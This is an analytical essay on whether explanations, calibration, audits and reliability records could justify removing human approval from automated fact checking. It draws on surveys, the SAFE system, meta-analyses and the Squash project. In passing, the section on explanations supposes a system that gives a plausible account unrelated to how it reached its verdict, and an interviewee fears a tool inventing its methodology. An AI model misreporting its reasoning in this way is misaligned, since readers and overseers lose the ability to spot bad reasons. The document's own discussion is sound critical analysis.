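# Whether explanations and technical guarantees can justify fully automated fact checking

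## What fact checkers do and what full automation would remove

Fact checking means finding out whether a public claim is true and publishing the answer with the evidence behind it. In an older sense, the term refers to the work of in-house checkers at magazines and publishers, who go through a story before it appears. Juneja and Mitra (2022), in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking*, describe how these checkers verify every line and remove errors without drawing attention to them. The debate over automation concerns external fact checking, in which an organisation such as PolitiFact in the United States or Full Fact in Britain publishes a verdict of true, false, misleading or not enough evidence on a claim already in circulation.

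Most fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 of them in 71 countries. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time staff, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year. Just over half (53.3%) had built AI tools into their work, mostly for research and translation and much less for writing. Over the next three years, 73% expected AI to play a supporting role and 5.8% expected it to take the lead, down from 12.9% a year earlier. These answers are good evidence of how fact checkers work now, but weaker evidence of what software could do, since the respondents have an obvious stake in the matter.

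The network also maintains the profession's common standard, the Code of Principles. According to Poynter, the journalism institute that houses the network, the code launched in September 2016, and external assessors review each signatory's compliance every year. *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, by the International Fact-Checking Network, sets out five principles and 31 criteria. The second principle, on sources, matters most for automation. It requires signatories to give their sources "in enough detail that readers can replicate their work", except where naming a source would endanger someone. Readers should be able to follow the same links and reach the same conclusion without having to trust the checker. One Polish fact checker avoids paid detection tools because her readers could not run them.

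### One claim, nine stages

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact checking, draws on ethnographies and interview studies to divide professional fact checking into nine stages: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct, and intervene. It does not suggest that every organisation goes through all nine, or in that order. To see what each stage involves, suppose a minister tells an interviewer that unemployment has fallen since the government took office.

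Somebody first has to notice the remark. Fact checkers monitor broadcasts, trending posts and tip lines where the public sends claims, and software already does much of this work by scanning transcripts and feeds for checkable sentences. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals in mid-2024 for *Show Me the Work*, and six of them used such tools. One, a Nigerian journalist, inferred from what he saw on screen that his tool for live debates tended to pick out superlatives and figures. The minister's sentence has neither, so such a tool might miss it.

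Choosing which claims to check is an editorial decision, often made in a weekly meeting. Evidence must be able to settle the claim, which rules out matters of taste, and the code asks signatories to choose mainly by reach and importance without concentrating unduly on one side. A claim about national unemployment is easily checkable and important enough, but an editor who picks it still has to keep count of how often she picks the opposition's claims. Software can rank claims by predicted "check-worthiness", roughly how much a claim matters to the public or how much harm it could do.

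Fact checkers then ask whether anyone has checked the claim before. According to interviews in *Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (2023), they tend to remember earlier checks and look them up in their own or their colleagues' records. Claim-matching software compares the new sentence with a database of published checks. But two sentences can match word for word and still be different claims. Someone who said "Unemployment has fallen since the government took office" two years ago was referring to different data and perhaps a different government. Kekatos and colleagues point out that claim matching is a well-established automated task, yet nobody has stated when two claims count as the same.

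Constructing the claim means deciding exactly what it asserts. Suppose that when the government took office the labour force was 10 million, with 6.4% of it out of work, and that it is now 10.6 million, with 6.1% out of work. The unemployment rate has fallen, but the number of unemployed people has risen from 640,000 to about 647,000. Even if nobody disputes these figures, the minister is right if the claim is about the rate and wrong if it is about the number of people. A fact checker also has to decide which month counts as the start, whether to use seasonally adjusted data, and which edition of the statistics to rely on, since statistical offices revise them. Software mostly lacks a counterpart to this stage. The nearest work that Kekatos and colleagues identified pairs claims about a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, with logical formulas that make counting and comparison explicit,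 but it does not fix the period, the population or the edition of the data. OpenFactCheck, a modular checking system, does part of the job by rewriting a claim so that it can stand alone. This step can replace "the government" with a particular government, but it leaves the measure and the period open. A language model asked about the minister's claim will settle on some reading as it answers, but that is different from having a step that fixes the reading, states it, and tests whether it is the right one.

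PolitiFact begins its checklist by asking the person who made the claim for the evidence behind it. Under the code, checkers should use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and more than one named source for each key element unless only one is relevant. So the checker writes to the minister's office, downloads the official series, and perhaps asks a labour economist whether a change in survey method explains the fall. Automated systems send queries to a search engine and rank the passages that come back. Warren and colleagues note that such systems have tended to work from secondary material such as Wikipedia and news articles, which fact checkers try to avoid. This difference is small for unemployment claims, because the official series is usually online. It is larger when the decisive fact is unpublished and someone has to phone a source to get it.

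To reach a verdict, the checker weighs the evidence she has found. In *Anatomy of a fact check*, an ethnography of American fact checkers, Graves (2017) found that verification at difficult moments relies more on factual coherence, meaning whether a claim fits with other accepted facts, than on direct comparison with the world. Here that might mean checking whether the labour force survey, the count of benefit claimants and the payroll figures agree. Organisations use their own verdict scales, which have no exact equivalents elsewhere. PolitiFact's has six points, while some organisations publish a sentence or two instead of a label. Colleagues usually have a say in the verdict. At one Polish organisation in the interviews of Warren and colleagues, the whole team must agree before an article appears. Software treats this stage as classification, using some evidence to assign a claim one of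 a fixed set of labels. Many systems score each document separately as supporting or refuting the claim, whereas a fact checker would compare the sources with each other.

The written justification has to satisfy the replication rule. For the minister's claim, the article would state how the claim was interpreted, link to the data series, name the two months compared and show the subtraction. Language models write such articles fluently, but there is no agreed test for whether an article is correct as a justification. Kekatos and colleagues propose testing whether the evidence the system actually consulted logically entails the reasons it publishes, but they found no general-purpose mechanism for checking this.

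Fact checkers' work continues after publication. Half a year later, the statistical office revises its figures and the fall disappears, so a verdict that was sound when published is now wrong. The code requires signatories to publish a corrections policy that covers revised conclusions, make corrections openly, and try to ensure that people who saw the original also see the correction. Staff do this by hand. OpenFactCheck's "edit" step changes newly generated text to fit the evidence, but does not revisit published verdicts when the evidence changes.

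Intervening means using the verdict to limit the claim's spread, for instance through a post on the channel where the claim is circulating or a platform label on the claim. Social media managers often handle this, and several of the fact checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed already used chatbots to write summaries or help distribute their checks.

### The automated pipeline beside the routine

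Researchers who build automated fact checkers work from a shorter list of tasks. *The State of Human-centered NLP Technology for Fact-checking* (Das, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into four steps. Claim detection finds and ranks claims and, in this paper's account, also matches them against earlier checks. Evidence retrieval collects documents, veracity prediction assigns the verdict, and a final step writes an explanation. Das, Liu and colleagues judged that the technology was not yet good enough to automate fact checking in practice. That 2023 judgement has little bearing on current systems, but the field still divides the task this way.

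The pipeline has nine stages but no developed step for determining a claim's exact scope or for correcting a published verdict. Kekatos and colleagues base this finding on 121 works, with a cut-off at the end of August 2026, and caution that absence from their collection does not prove that nothing exists. A company could have built either step without publishing it.

Gaps in interpreting claims and correcting verdicts matter more when no person is there to fill them. If the system takes the minister to mean the number of unemployed people when his listeners took him to mean the rate, its retrieval, verdict and justification can all be flawless and still address the wrong claim. Correction gets harder as verdicts accumulate. Journalists who publish a few checks a week can remember most of them, but a service that publishes 1,000 verdicts a day has 365,000 to keep up to date after a year,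 many of them based on statistics that will be revised.

### Where a person can stand

A person can take part in this process in four ways. She can draft the check by gathering the evidence and writing it up. She can approve it by reading a finished draft, whether a person or software produced it, and deciding whether to publish it. She can audit by redoing a sample of published verdicts. Or she can hear appeals from people who think a published verdict is wrong.

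Under full automation, a system chooses a claim, checks it and publishes a verdict without a person approving that verdict. The lack of human approval distinguishes full automation from the many arrangements in which software does the drafting and an editor approves the result. Full automation is compatible with audits and appeals, and a serious proposal would include both. Human approval doesn't have to come from an editor. In Community Notes, the programme on X in which contributors propose notes on posts, ratings by other contributors decide which notes all users see, so the raters provide the human approval.

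Suppose a service produces 1,000 verdicts a day and 5% of them, or 50, are wrong. Auditors who recheck a random 100 after publication will find about five of the errors. Over a few weeks, this gives a good estimate of the error rate, but about 45 wrong verdicts a day stay up until someone notices and appeals. An approver who reviews every verdict before publication would see all 50, but she would stop only those she recognised as wrong, and none if she approved everything without checking.

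### Explanations and assurance mechanisms

Those who think approval could be removed point to two kinds of feature that might replace it. An explanation accounts for a system's verdict with reasons in words, cited evidence or a stated level of certainty. For the minister's claim, it might consist of two figures from the statistical office, a link to the table and a sentence saying that the rate fell while the number of unemployed people rose. An assurance mechanism is meant to show that the system is reliable. One example is a runtime monitor, a separate program that monitors the system as it runs and blocks any verdict that cites no source. Audits, statistical error bounds and mathematical proofs are also assurance mechanisms.

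An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, meaning that it reports what produced the verdict. A system might label the minister's claim true because similarly worded claims were mostly true in its training data, then write a paragraph about the labour force survey. Every sentence in that paragraph could be correct, and a reader who checked the link would find the figures there. But she would not learn why the system labelled the claim true, or what it would do with a similar claim that is false. A faithful explanation doesn't make the verdict right, but it is useful because it lets readers see when the system relied on a bad reason.

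Stated certainty raises a different issue, calibration, which is how closely a system's stated certainty matches how often it is right. Of the verdicts that a well-calibrated system gives at 80% certainty, 80% are correct. Calibration describes these verdicts as a group, so it doesn't identify which 20% are wrong.

Calibration makes sensible abstention possible. A system abstains when its certainty is too low, giving no verdict and either leaving the claim unchecked or passing it to a person. This differs from publishing a verdict of "not enough evidence", which is a finding about the world and can be useful. One fact checker told Warren and colleagues that a lack of information is itself information. A system with a strict enough certainty threshold can keep its error rate low by declining most of the hard claims, so an error rate means little without the share of claims the system answered.

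Overreliance is the human error of accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Both readers and the editor who approves the output can make this error. A fluent explanation might help prevent it by showing people what to check, but it might also give them a reason to stop checking.

There are three positions on whether human review can be removed from fact checking. The first is that it can, if automated verdicts are accurate enough and if explanations and assurance mechanisms keep the remaining errors few and visible. The second is that a person must decide each verdict and answer for it, with software as an aid. The third, a middle position, is that machines should write as many checks as they can while people decide which ones to publish. Supporters of these positions disagree about how accurate automated verdicts are, whether explanations accurately reflect how the system reached its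 verdicts, whether explanations help people catch errors, and how much of the process technical guarantees cover.

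## The case for removing human approval

Anyone who wants to remove human approval has to show that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits and that something else can serve the same purpose. The drawbacks are greatest where claims never get checked because they have to wait for a person.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 checkable claims circulate in a day. A team of fact checkers can approve 20 verdicts, of which 2% are wrong, while an automated system can publish verdicts on all 1,000, of which 10% are wrong. On average, the team publishes 19.6 correct verdicts and 0.4 wrong ones, and leaves 980 claims without a verdict. The system publishes 900 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones. It does more good overall unless a wrong verdict does more than about nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. That ratio varies from claim to claim. A wrong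 verdict on a minor statistic does little harm, but a wrong verdict that contaminated water is safe to drink could outweigh hundreds of correct ones.

An experiment led by Cameron Martel, a marketing professor at Johns Hopkins University, provides some evidence of how much correct verdicts help. More than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines, and half of the participants saw warning labels on the false ones. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that the labels reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Sharing fell by more than 16% even among people with little trust in fact checkers. But the labels were always right, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm that wrong labels do.

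Delay is also a problem, because a late verdict misses many of the people who saw the claim. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that professional fact checking and Community Notes both depend on human labour, and that raters often agree too late to counter a false post in real time. An AI assistant can answer within seconds. Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok, the chatbot built into X, in the spring of 2025, and found that its replies typically came before any Community Note with helpful status. People also ask chatbots for fact checks, and Indicator reports an estimate of almost 1.4 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity in about six months of 2025.

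None of these researchers concludes that people should stop approving verdicts. Bobek and colleagues see AI assistants as an early complement to crowd checking. Martel told Glauser that AI, crowds and professionals work best together, with human fact checkers taking the breaking news and the claims that AI systems can't easily verify. The case for full automation therefore has to draw on arguments about other subjects, such as medical diagnosis and computer simulation.

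### Letting anyone check

Fact checkers already accept the premise of the inspection argument, since under the replication rule in their code a verdict's authority depends on the evidence, not on who approved it. If a system publishes its interpretation of the claim, its sources and each step of its reasoning, readers can repeat its work too. Some of them, such as the minister's press office and the opposition, have strong reasons to look for mistakes. Their objections lead to corrections, and an editor who reads the draft first is only one of thousands of readers.

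How well this works depends on how many people read the verdict. Suppose each reader of a wrong verdict independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of checking it, spotting the mistake and reporting it. The chance that at least one of *n* readers reports it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is more than 99% for 5,000 readers but less than 10% for 100. Even with many readers, the first report comes on average from the thousandth, whereas an editor who spots the mistake stops it before publication.

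Open challenge therefore protects widely read verdicts best, as long as some readers check them. But many of the verdicts automation would add are on claims that nobody has time to check now, and many of those verdicts would have few readers. Bobek and colleagues found, for example, that Grok's replies rarely reach anyone beyond the user who asked.

A reader can inspect a verdict without a faithful explanation of how the system reached it. For example, she can follow the link to the statistical office and confirm that the unemployment rate fell. But she can't tell from a list of sources what is missing. If the system never retrieved the notice announcing a change in survey method, the verdict may be wrong even though every citation is accurate. To catch that, she has to know the subject or repeat the search herself.

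Somebody also has to rule on the challenges. A system that reviews its own verdict may repeat its mistake, and if people review it instead, human labour returns after publication, though there would be much less of it. If readers challenge 2% of 1,000 daily verdicts, staff have 20 to decide, all of which somebody had a reason to doubt. This is an advantage over reading every draft, but it requires a dependable way to correct published verdicts, which is one of the steps that automated pipelines lack.

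### Trusting a record instead of reasons

On the reliability argument, trust in a system should rest on testing, and the system need not give reasons. Defenders of opaque diagnostic software have made this argument in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium for decades without being sure how it stabilised mood. Treatments with a convincing theory behind them have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because removing more tissue was supposed to keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a plausible explanation can make an untested method look better than it is. If an opaque system diagnoses disease more accurately than one that people can follow, insisting on the less accurate system means more missed diagnoses.

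The medical version of the argument requires regulators to restrict each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, developers to test it on varied data and against current practice, and someone to keep auditing it in use. One pneumonia model shows why the task matters. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually send them straight to intensive care. This ranking correctly predicted who would die under normal treatment, but it would have been a dangerous guide to who needed treatment. Similarly, a fact-checking system that learns from published verdicts might predict very well what fact checkers say about the claims they choose to check, but do much worse on the claims they pass over, which are the ones full automation is meant to reach.

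*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the argument a general form called computational reliabilism. It concerns computer simulations, whose results can depend on more steps than any person could follow and check. On this view, someone is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable simulation, meaning one that tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. A single success isn't enough, which the paper illustrates with an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good.

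Durán and Formanek also want reasons for calling a process reliable, and they list four sources. The strongest is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly implements its model and that its results match the world. Robustness analysis means looking for results that quite different models share. The other two are a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which is weak on its own. Each source must itself be reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain ends. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), reliability in the later version also depends partly on whether scientific and public communities come to accept a system.

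In fact checking, validation means comparing a system's verdicts with the truth, which is usually taken to be what human experts decided. People would still judge claims, but they would grade a sample instead of approving each verdict. This makes the reliability argument more plausible, since a service can have experts grade a few hundred verdicts a month with great care. The system's measured accuracy would still depend on the quality of that grading.

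*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that reliable models can still fail to provide knowledge, and compares their outputs with beliefs that are true by luck or that rest on statistics alone. Suppose 95% of the minister's past claims were true. A rule that labeled all of them "true" would be right 95% of the time, but nobody would call it fact checking, and it would miss every false claim he made. A useful record therefore has to show how accurately the system labels false claims, as well as its overall success rate.

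The other objection is about which reliability records to compare. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that a comparison of two agents' reliability can come out differently at different levels of abstraction. A system might be more reliable than an editor on political claims overall, less reliable on claims about last night's events, and more reliable on claims about official statistics. If the minister makes a claim about last night's unemployment figures, it isn't obvious which record should count. This doesn't defeat the reliability argument, but it gives supporters a reason to favour removing human approval only for particular kinds of claim, much as in the medical version.

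### The "superhuman" claim of 2024

In 2024 a system from Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind seemed to have such a record. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts and check each one against Google Search results. It was built to grade the output of other language models, not to check politicians' claims. The Decoder reported that SAFE gave the same rating as human annotators on 72% of 16,011 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 and the humans in 19. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the human annotators. Wei and colleagues wrote that language-model agents can achieve "superhuman rating performance".

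VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* quoted Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, who objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. The published figures support him. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the humans were wrong on at least 23% of all the facts (81% of the 28% on which they and SAFE differed), which is too many errors on simple facts for a professional to keep the job.

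Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that the human ratings came from an earlier project, FActScore, whose annotators could use only preset Wikipedia pages. Those annotators had to mark a true fact as unsupported if the page left it out. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with access to the whole internet rate 786 facts from generated biographies, and SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.48% of them. That agreement rate is respectable, but it is not evidence of superhuman performance.

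SAFE also made mistakes when extracting claims, before it searched for evidence. In *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators checked 451 facts that SAFE had extracted and found 12.68% incomplete, about half of these because a condition was missing. Leaving "since the government took office" off "unemployment has fallen", for example, changes the claim and may change the verdict. In *VERISCORE* (2024), three annotators compared SAFE's extracted claims with those from a newer method and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

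SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rate has no bearing on current systems, and a more recent comparison gives better results for automated checking. *DeepFact* (2026) tested an automated verifier on 200 statements from ExpertQA, a collection of answers to experts' questions. The verifier disagreed with the dataset's labels on 90 of them, but 14 of those were sentences that arguably have no truth value, such as generic advice. When experts re-rated 30 of the other 76 without knowing which label came from the verifier, they sided with the verifier on 28. If the same proportion held for the rest, and if the labels that the verifier agreed with were right, its success rate on checkable statements would rise from 59% to about 97%. Both assumptions are generous to the verifier. The experts could also use language models themselves, which may have biased them towards its answers. Still, the result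 supports the reliability argument's claim that human labels can be bad enough to hide how well a system performs.

### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

Even a fairly accurate system would seem to benefit from a second look, but a reviewer can also turn correct verdicts into wrong ones. Let the system err at rate *e*. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of its errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct verdicts. The error rate after review is

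e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors she misses and the second the errors she introduces. Review helps when this total is smaller than *e*, which simplifies to

e > f / (c + f)

Suppose a reviewer catches 30% of errors and overturns 5% of correct verdicts. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, she fixes 30 of them but overturns 45 of the 900 correct ones, leaving 115 wrong and raising the error rate from 10% to 11.5%. If the system gets 200 wrong, she fixes 60 and overturns 40, and the rate falls from 20% to 18%. She adds more errors than she fixes whenever the system's error rate is below about 14.3% (0.05/0.35).

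A reviewer who reduced errors last year can therefore add errors this year, just because the system has improved. If the system's error rate were 2%, the same reviewer would raise it to 6.3%. A better reviewer, who catches 80% of errors and overturns 1% of correct verdicts, helps as long as the system errs more than about 1.2% of the time. The formula therefore supports removing weak review from strong systems, but gives little reason to remove careful review by people who know the subject.

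It also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, which they probably aren't. A better system may leave only subtle errors, which are harder to catch, and a reviewer who rarely finds errors may stop looking. But she may also overturn fewer correct verdicts once she trusts the system.

A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes the reviewer replaces a verdict she rejects with the opposite one. Often, she decides only whether to publish it. If she can only block verdicts, then in the example with 100 errors she blocks 30 wrong verdicts and 45 correct ones, and 925 go out, of which 70 are wrong. The error rate among published verdicts falls to 7.6%. With a veto, review lowers that rate whenever *c* is greater than *f*, however accurate the system already is. However, 45 correct verdicts are never published, and the verdicts that are published appear later. Supporters of full automation then have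 to argue from scale and speed, because accuracy no longer supports their case.

Reviewing only some verdicts can also leave fewer errors than reviewing all of them. Suppose the system reports high certainty for 800 of its 1,000 verdicts, which have a 5% error rate, and low certainty for the other 200, which have a 30% error rate. If the original reviewer checks only the uncertain 200, errors fall from 100 to 89, whereas checking all 1,000 raises them to 115. This works only if the verdicts reported with low certainty are in fact more likely to be wrong.

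### What experiments on human-AI teams found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) assembled the largest body of evidence at the time on whether real reviewers help. They preregistered their methods, screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

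Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding a person made results worse than AI alone when AI was the stronger of the two (−0.54), but the combination beat both when people were stronger (+0.46). Combinations also did worse than the better of the two on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a fact checker does with a verdict scale (−0.27). Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to these results.

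Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two experiments that fit the formula well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both. In the first, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. In the second, people classified images of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

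For fact checking, this favours full automation only where the system already outperforms the people who would review it. That has to be established beforehand, whereas the meta-analysis identifies the better performer from the experiments' results. The average also combines widely varying results. The usual measure of variation between experiments, *I*², was 97.7%, which means that almost all the spread reflects real differences rather than chance. Many participants were crowdworkers or students. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This resembles approval, but people could normally substitute their own answer, so the results don't show what a simple veto would do.

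The same three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. They again find that combinations of people and AI do better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two is better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The paper is a useful update but not an independent replication.

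In the new data, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, and explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings are exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain them. Neither meta-analysis reports separate results for professional fact checkers, so the values of *c* and *f* for an experienced editor reading a machine's draft are unknown.

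## The case for keeping a person responsible for each verdict

Supporters of human approval can argue that checking takes judgement about context, that the decisive evidence is often offline or closed to software, and that somebody has to answer for a published verdict and correct it. They don't need to show that editors make fewer mistakes than software. Better software would weaken the first argument and better access to evidence would weaken the second, but the third would still apply to a system that was almost always right.

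### Judgement about context

Graves, the ethnographer of American fact checkers, reviewed research on automation and interviewed fact checkers and computer scientists for the Reuters Institute's 2018 report *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*. He reported that software had made progress on a narrow range of simple factual claims, but that much fact checking required judgement and sensitivity to context far beyond the software's abilities. He expected automated systems to need human supervision "for the foreseeable future".

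Full Fact's *How does Automated Fact Checking work?* (2021) makes a similar forecast, calling fully automated verification "a (very!) long way from being useful" for two reasons. People leave a lot unsaid because they assume that their listeners share their background knowledge, and many of the most interesting questions cannot be answered by looking something up in a database. Full Fact was nevertheless building a prototype to check the few sentences that were simple enough, so that its staff could see which claims deserved a closer look.

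These forecasts are weak evidence about what software can do in 2026. The academic systems that Full Fact had in mind mostly relied on Wikipedia or covered a single technical field. A current language model can spot that the minister's claim about unemployment has two readings, and can check both. Knowing which one his audience heard is harder, because that depends on what people in the country had been arguing about that week. Similarly, a Ukrainian journalist told Warren and colleagues in 2024 that she thought explaining a misrepresented quote or a misplaced emphasis would still take a journalist who knew the culture and the audience.

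Fact checkers have not become more supportive of automation since then. In the International Fact-Checking Network's latest survey, the share who expected AI to take the lead had more than halved in a year. But fact checkers also find their own judgement hard to describe. The director of a Polish organisation told Warren and colleagues that he relied partly on "instinct", and an Indian fact checker said that after almost six years his mind processed misinformation quickly. Nobody can program a skill like that as a set of rules, although a model trained on thousands of past verdicts might learn it. A verdict that rests on instinct also fits poorly with the profession's replication rule.

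### Why the makers of Squash brought people back

A team at Duke University's Reporters' Lab tried to do fact checking without people, then changed its mind. From 2017 to 2021, it developed Squash, a system that displayed fact checks on screen during live speeches and debates. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and led the project, describes how it worked in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021). Google's software turned the speech into text, an algorithm called ClaimBuster picked out sentences that seemed worth checking, and Squash searched a database of published fact checks for matches. When it found one, it displayed a summary of the earlier check.

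Squash made errors in both transcribing speech and matching claims. When a former governor of Iowa spoke about a powerful storm in his state, the transcript began "Armpit sweat". Squash also matched a remark by Donald Trump about men walking on the moon with a fact check about the bureaucracy of getting a road permit, because both contained the word "years". More often it displayed nothing. It found two matches during a Joe Biden news conference that lasted more than an hour. The team couldn't use it for state and local events because too few published fact checks existed, and estimated that it needed dozens of checks on a single candidate to work well.

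So the team built Gardener, a tool that let an editor choose the best of the suggested matches or reject them all. In Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), Adair and his colleague Mark Stencel wrote that AI was "not yet smart enough to make final decisions". They had also brought in a student to work on their daily email of checkable claims, which journalists tended to ignore. The student picked the best claims and wrote a livelier message around them. That change is evidence about how to get a busy journalist's attention, not about whether software can reach a verdict.

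Most of Squash's mistakes came from the software of its time. A current language model would be unlikely to confuse the moon with a road permit, and a system that researches new claims doesn't have to wait for someone else to publish a check. One problem with the display is harder to dismiss. The team labelled every pop-up "Related fact-check" because the politician's words might differ from those in the earlier check. In a debate, viewers couldn't always tell whether a "False" rating referred to Biden's last statement or Trump's, and the rating stayed up for 15 seconds, long enough for two more claims. An organisation that shows a correct verdict beside the wrong statement accuses someone of a falsehood they didn't utter. But it could decide once how closely two statements must match and have software apply that rule.

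### What fact checkers ask of an explanation

A person responsible for a verdict needs to know how the software reached it. The most direct evidence in this report of what that would take comes from interviews by Warren and colleagues. The researchers advertised on professional mailing lists, on social media and at an international fact-checking conference, received 31 genuine replies, and interviewed ten people from five continents with between two and twelve years' experience. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists. In video calls of about an hour, held in English, each talked through a claim they had recently checked.

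One researcher then coded the transcripts line by line, and the team grouped the codes into themes. No new themes emerged after the eighth interview. Interviews with ten volunteers about their own habits can show what the people who would have to approve automated verdicts look for, but not how common a view is in the profession.

Nine of the ten interviewees talked about explaining how a tool works. An American journalist who trains others would like a tool to tell her, for example, that it had searched everything a person tweeted in the past 12 months and then narrowed the results with certain keywords. One tool she had used offered a 20-page academic paper on deep learning instead, and she couldn't understand it. The interviewees also wanted to see the exact piece of evidence behind a verdict. A Polish fact checker who looks for manipulated videos asked for the moment when the speaker's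 lips move wrongly, so that she could show it to her readers.

The fact checkers were not satisfied with uncertainty expressed as a percentage. The Polish director asked what the difference was between 65 and 74. Another Polish fact checker said a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that the key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Warren and colleagues add that a tool should identify missing evidence so that the fact checker can ask someone about it. The Ukrainian journalist had done this when she asked environmental experts whether a figure was realistic.

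None of this proves that a person has to approve the verdict. Readers could use the same search terms, timestamps and reasons for doubt to repeat a fully automated check. The interviewees' own articles also leave things out, presenting research that may have been chaotic as if it were orderly. The interviewees disagreed about how closely an explanation has to match what the software did. The Polish fact checker who wanted timestamps would accept helpful clues even if the "black box" worked differently, but the American trainer worried that a tool might give a made-up account of its methodology.

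Warren and colleagues nevertheless oppose the pursuit of full automation, partly because such systems "may be easier to subvert as political winds shift". An owner could change a system's instructions overnight and affect every verdict it gives. An owner who wanted to change a newsroom's verdicts would have to persuade or replace its staff, some of whom would object in public. But most fact-checking organisations are small, and losing a major funder could silence one just as quickly. Warren and colleagues present the subversion of automated systems as a possibility and give no example of it.

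### False claims that nothing contradicts

Even a system with excellent judgement needs evidence. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, point out that for many false claims nobody has published the evidence that would refute them. Their main example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Credible news outlets would probably have covered this if it were true, but nobody had a reason to report that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the mistaken belief that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

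Glockner and colleagues use the term "global counter-evidence" for evidence that rules a claim out wherever it came from. Official statistics, for instance, can refute a claim about incomes. Without such evidence, a fact checker needs a "source guarantee", an assurance that the document she has found is what the claimant relied on or describes the same event. For example, the claim that the Biden administration would start "spying" on bank accounts in 2022 was based on tax legislation that contained no such plan. The legislation doesn't contradict the claim either, so a fact checker can use it to refute the claim only if she knows that the claimant relied on it.

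When a claim misreads a document, software that searches with the claim's words faces a circular problem. The document looks irrelevant until the software detects the misreading, which it can't do without the document.

Glockner and colleagues read the articles that refuted 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 claims that depended on things like manipulated images, scam websites or impostor messages. In 49 of the remaining 75, about two-thirds, the fact checkers needed the source guarantee.

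| Main way in which fact checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's source or reasoning didn't support it | 35 | 46.7% |
| Found evidence that ruled it out wherever it came from | 20 | 26.7% |
| Traced it to a source without credibility, such as satire | 14 | 18.7% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 | 6.7% |
| Relied entirely on experts' statements | 1 | 1.3% |

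Fact checkers can't tell from a claim's wording which approach it will need. No comparable figures existed for checking a claim that 90% of rural women in Morocco were illiterate, even though it sounds like one that official figures could settle. The fact checkers refuted it because it relied on a ten-year-old document.

Counting the documents for and against a claim is not a reliable way to reach a verdict. In one collection of evidence that Snopes had used, most of the documents with a clear position supported the claim, although most of the claims were false. In 45.5% of cases, annotators saw no position in the passage. Fact checkers link to both the original claim and the material behind it, so a reader who doesn't know how these sources are related can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

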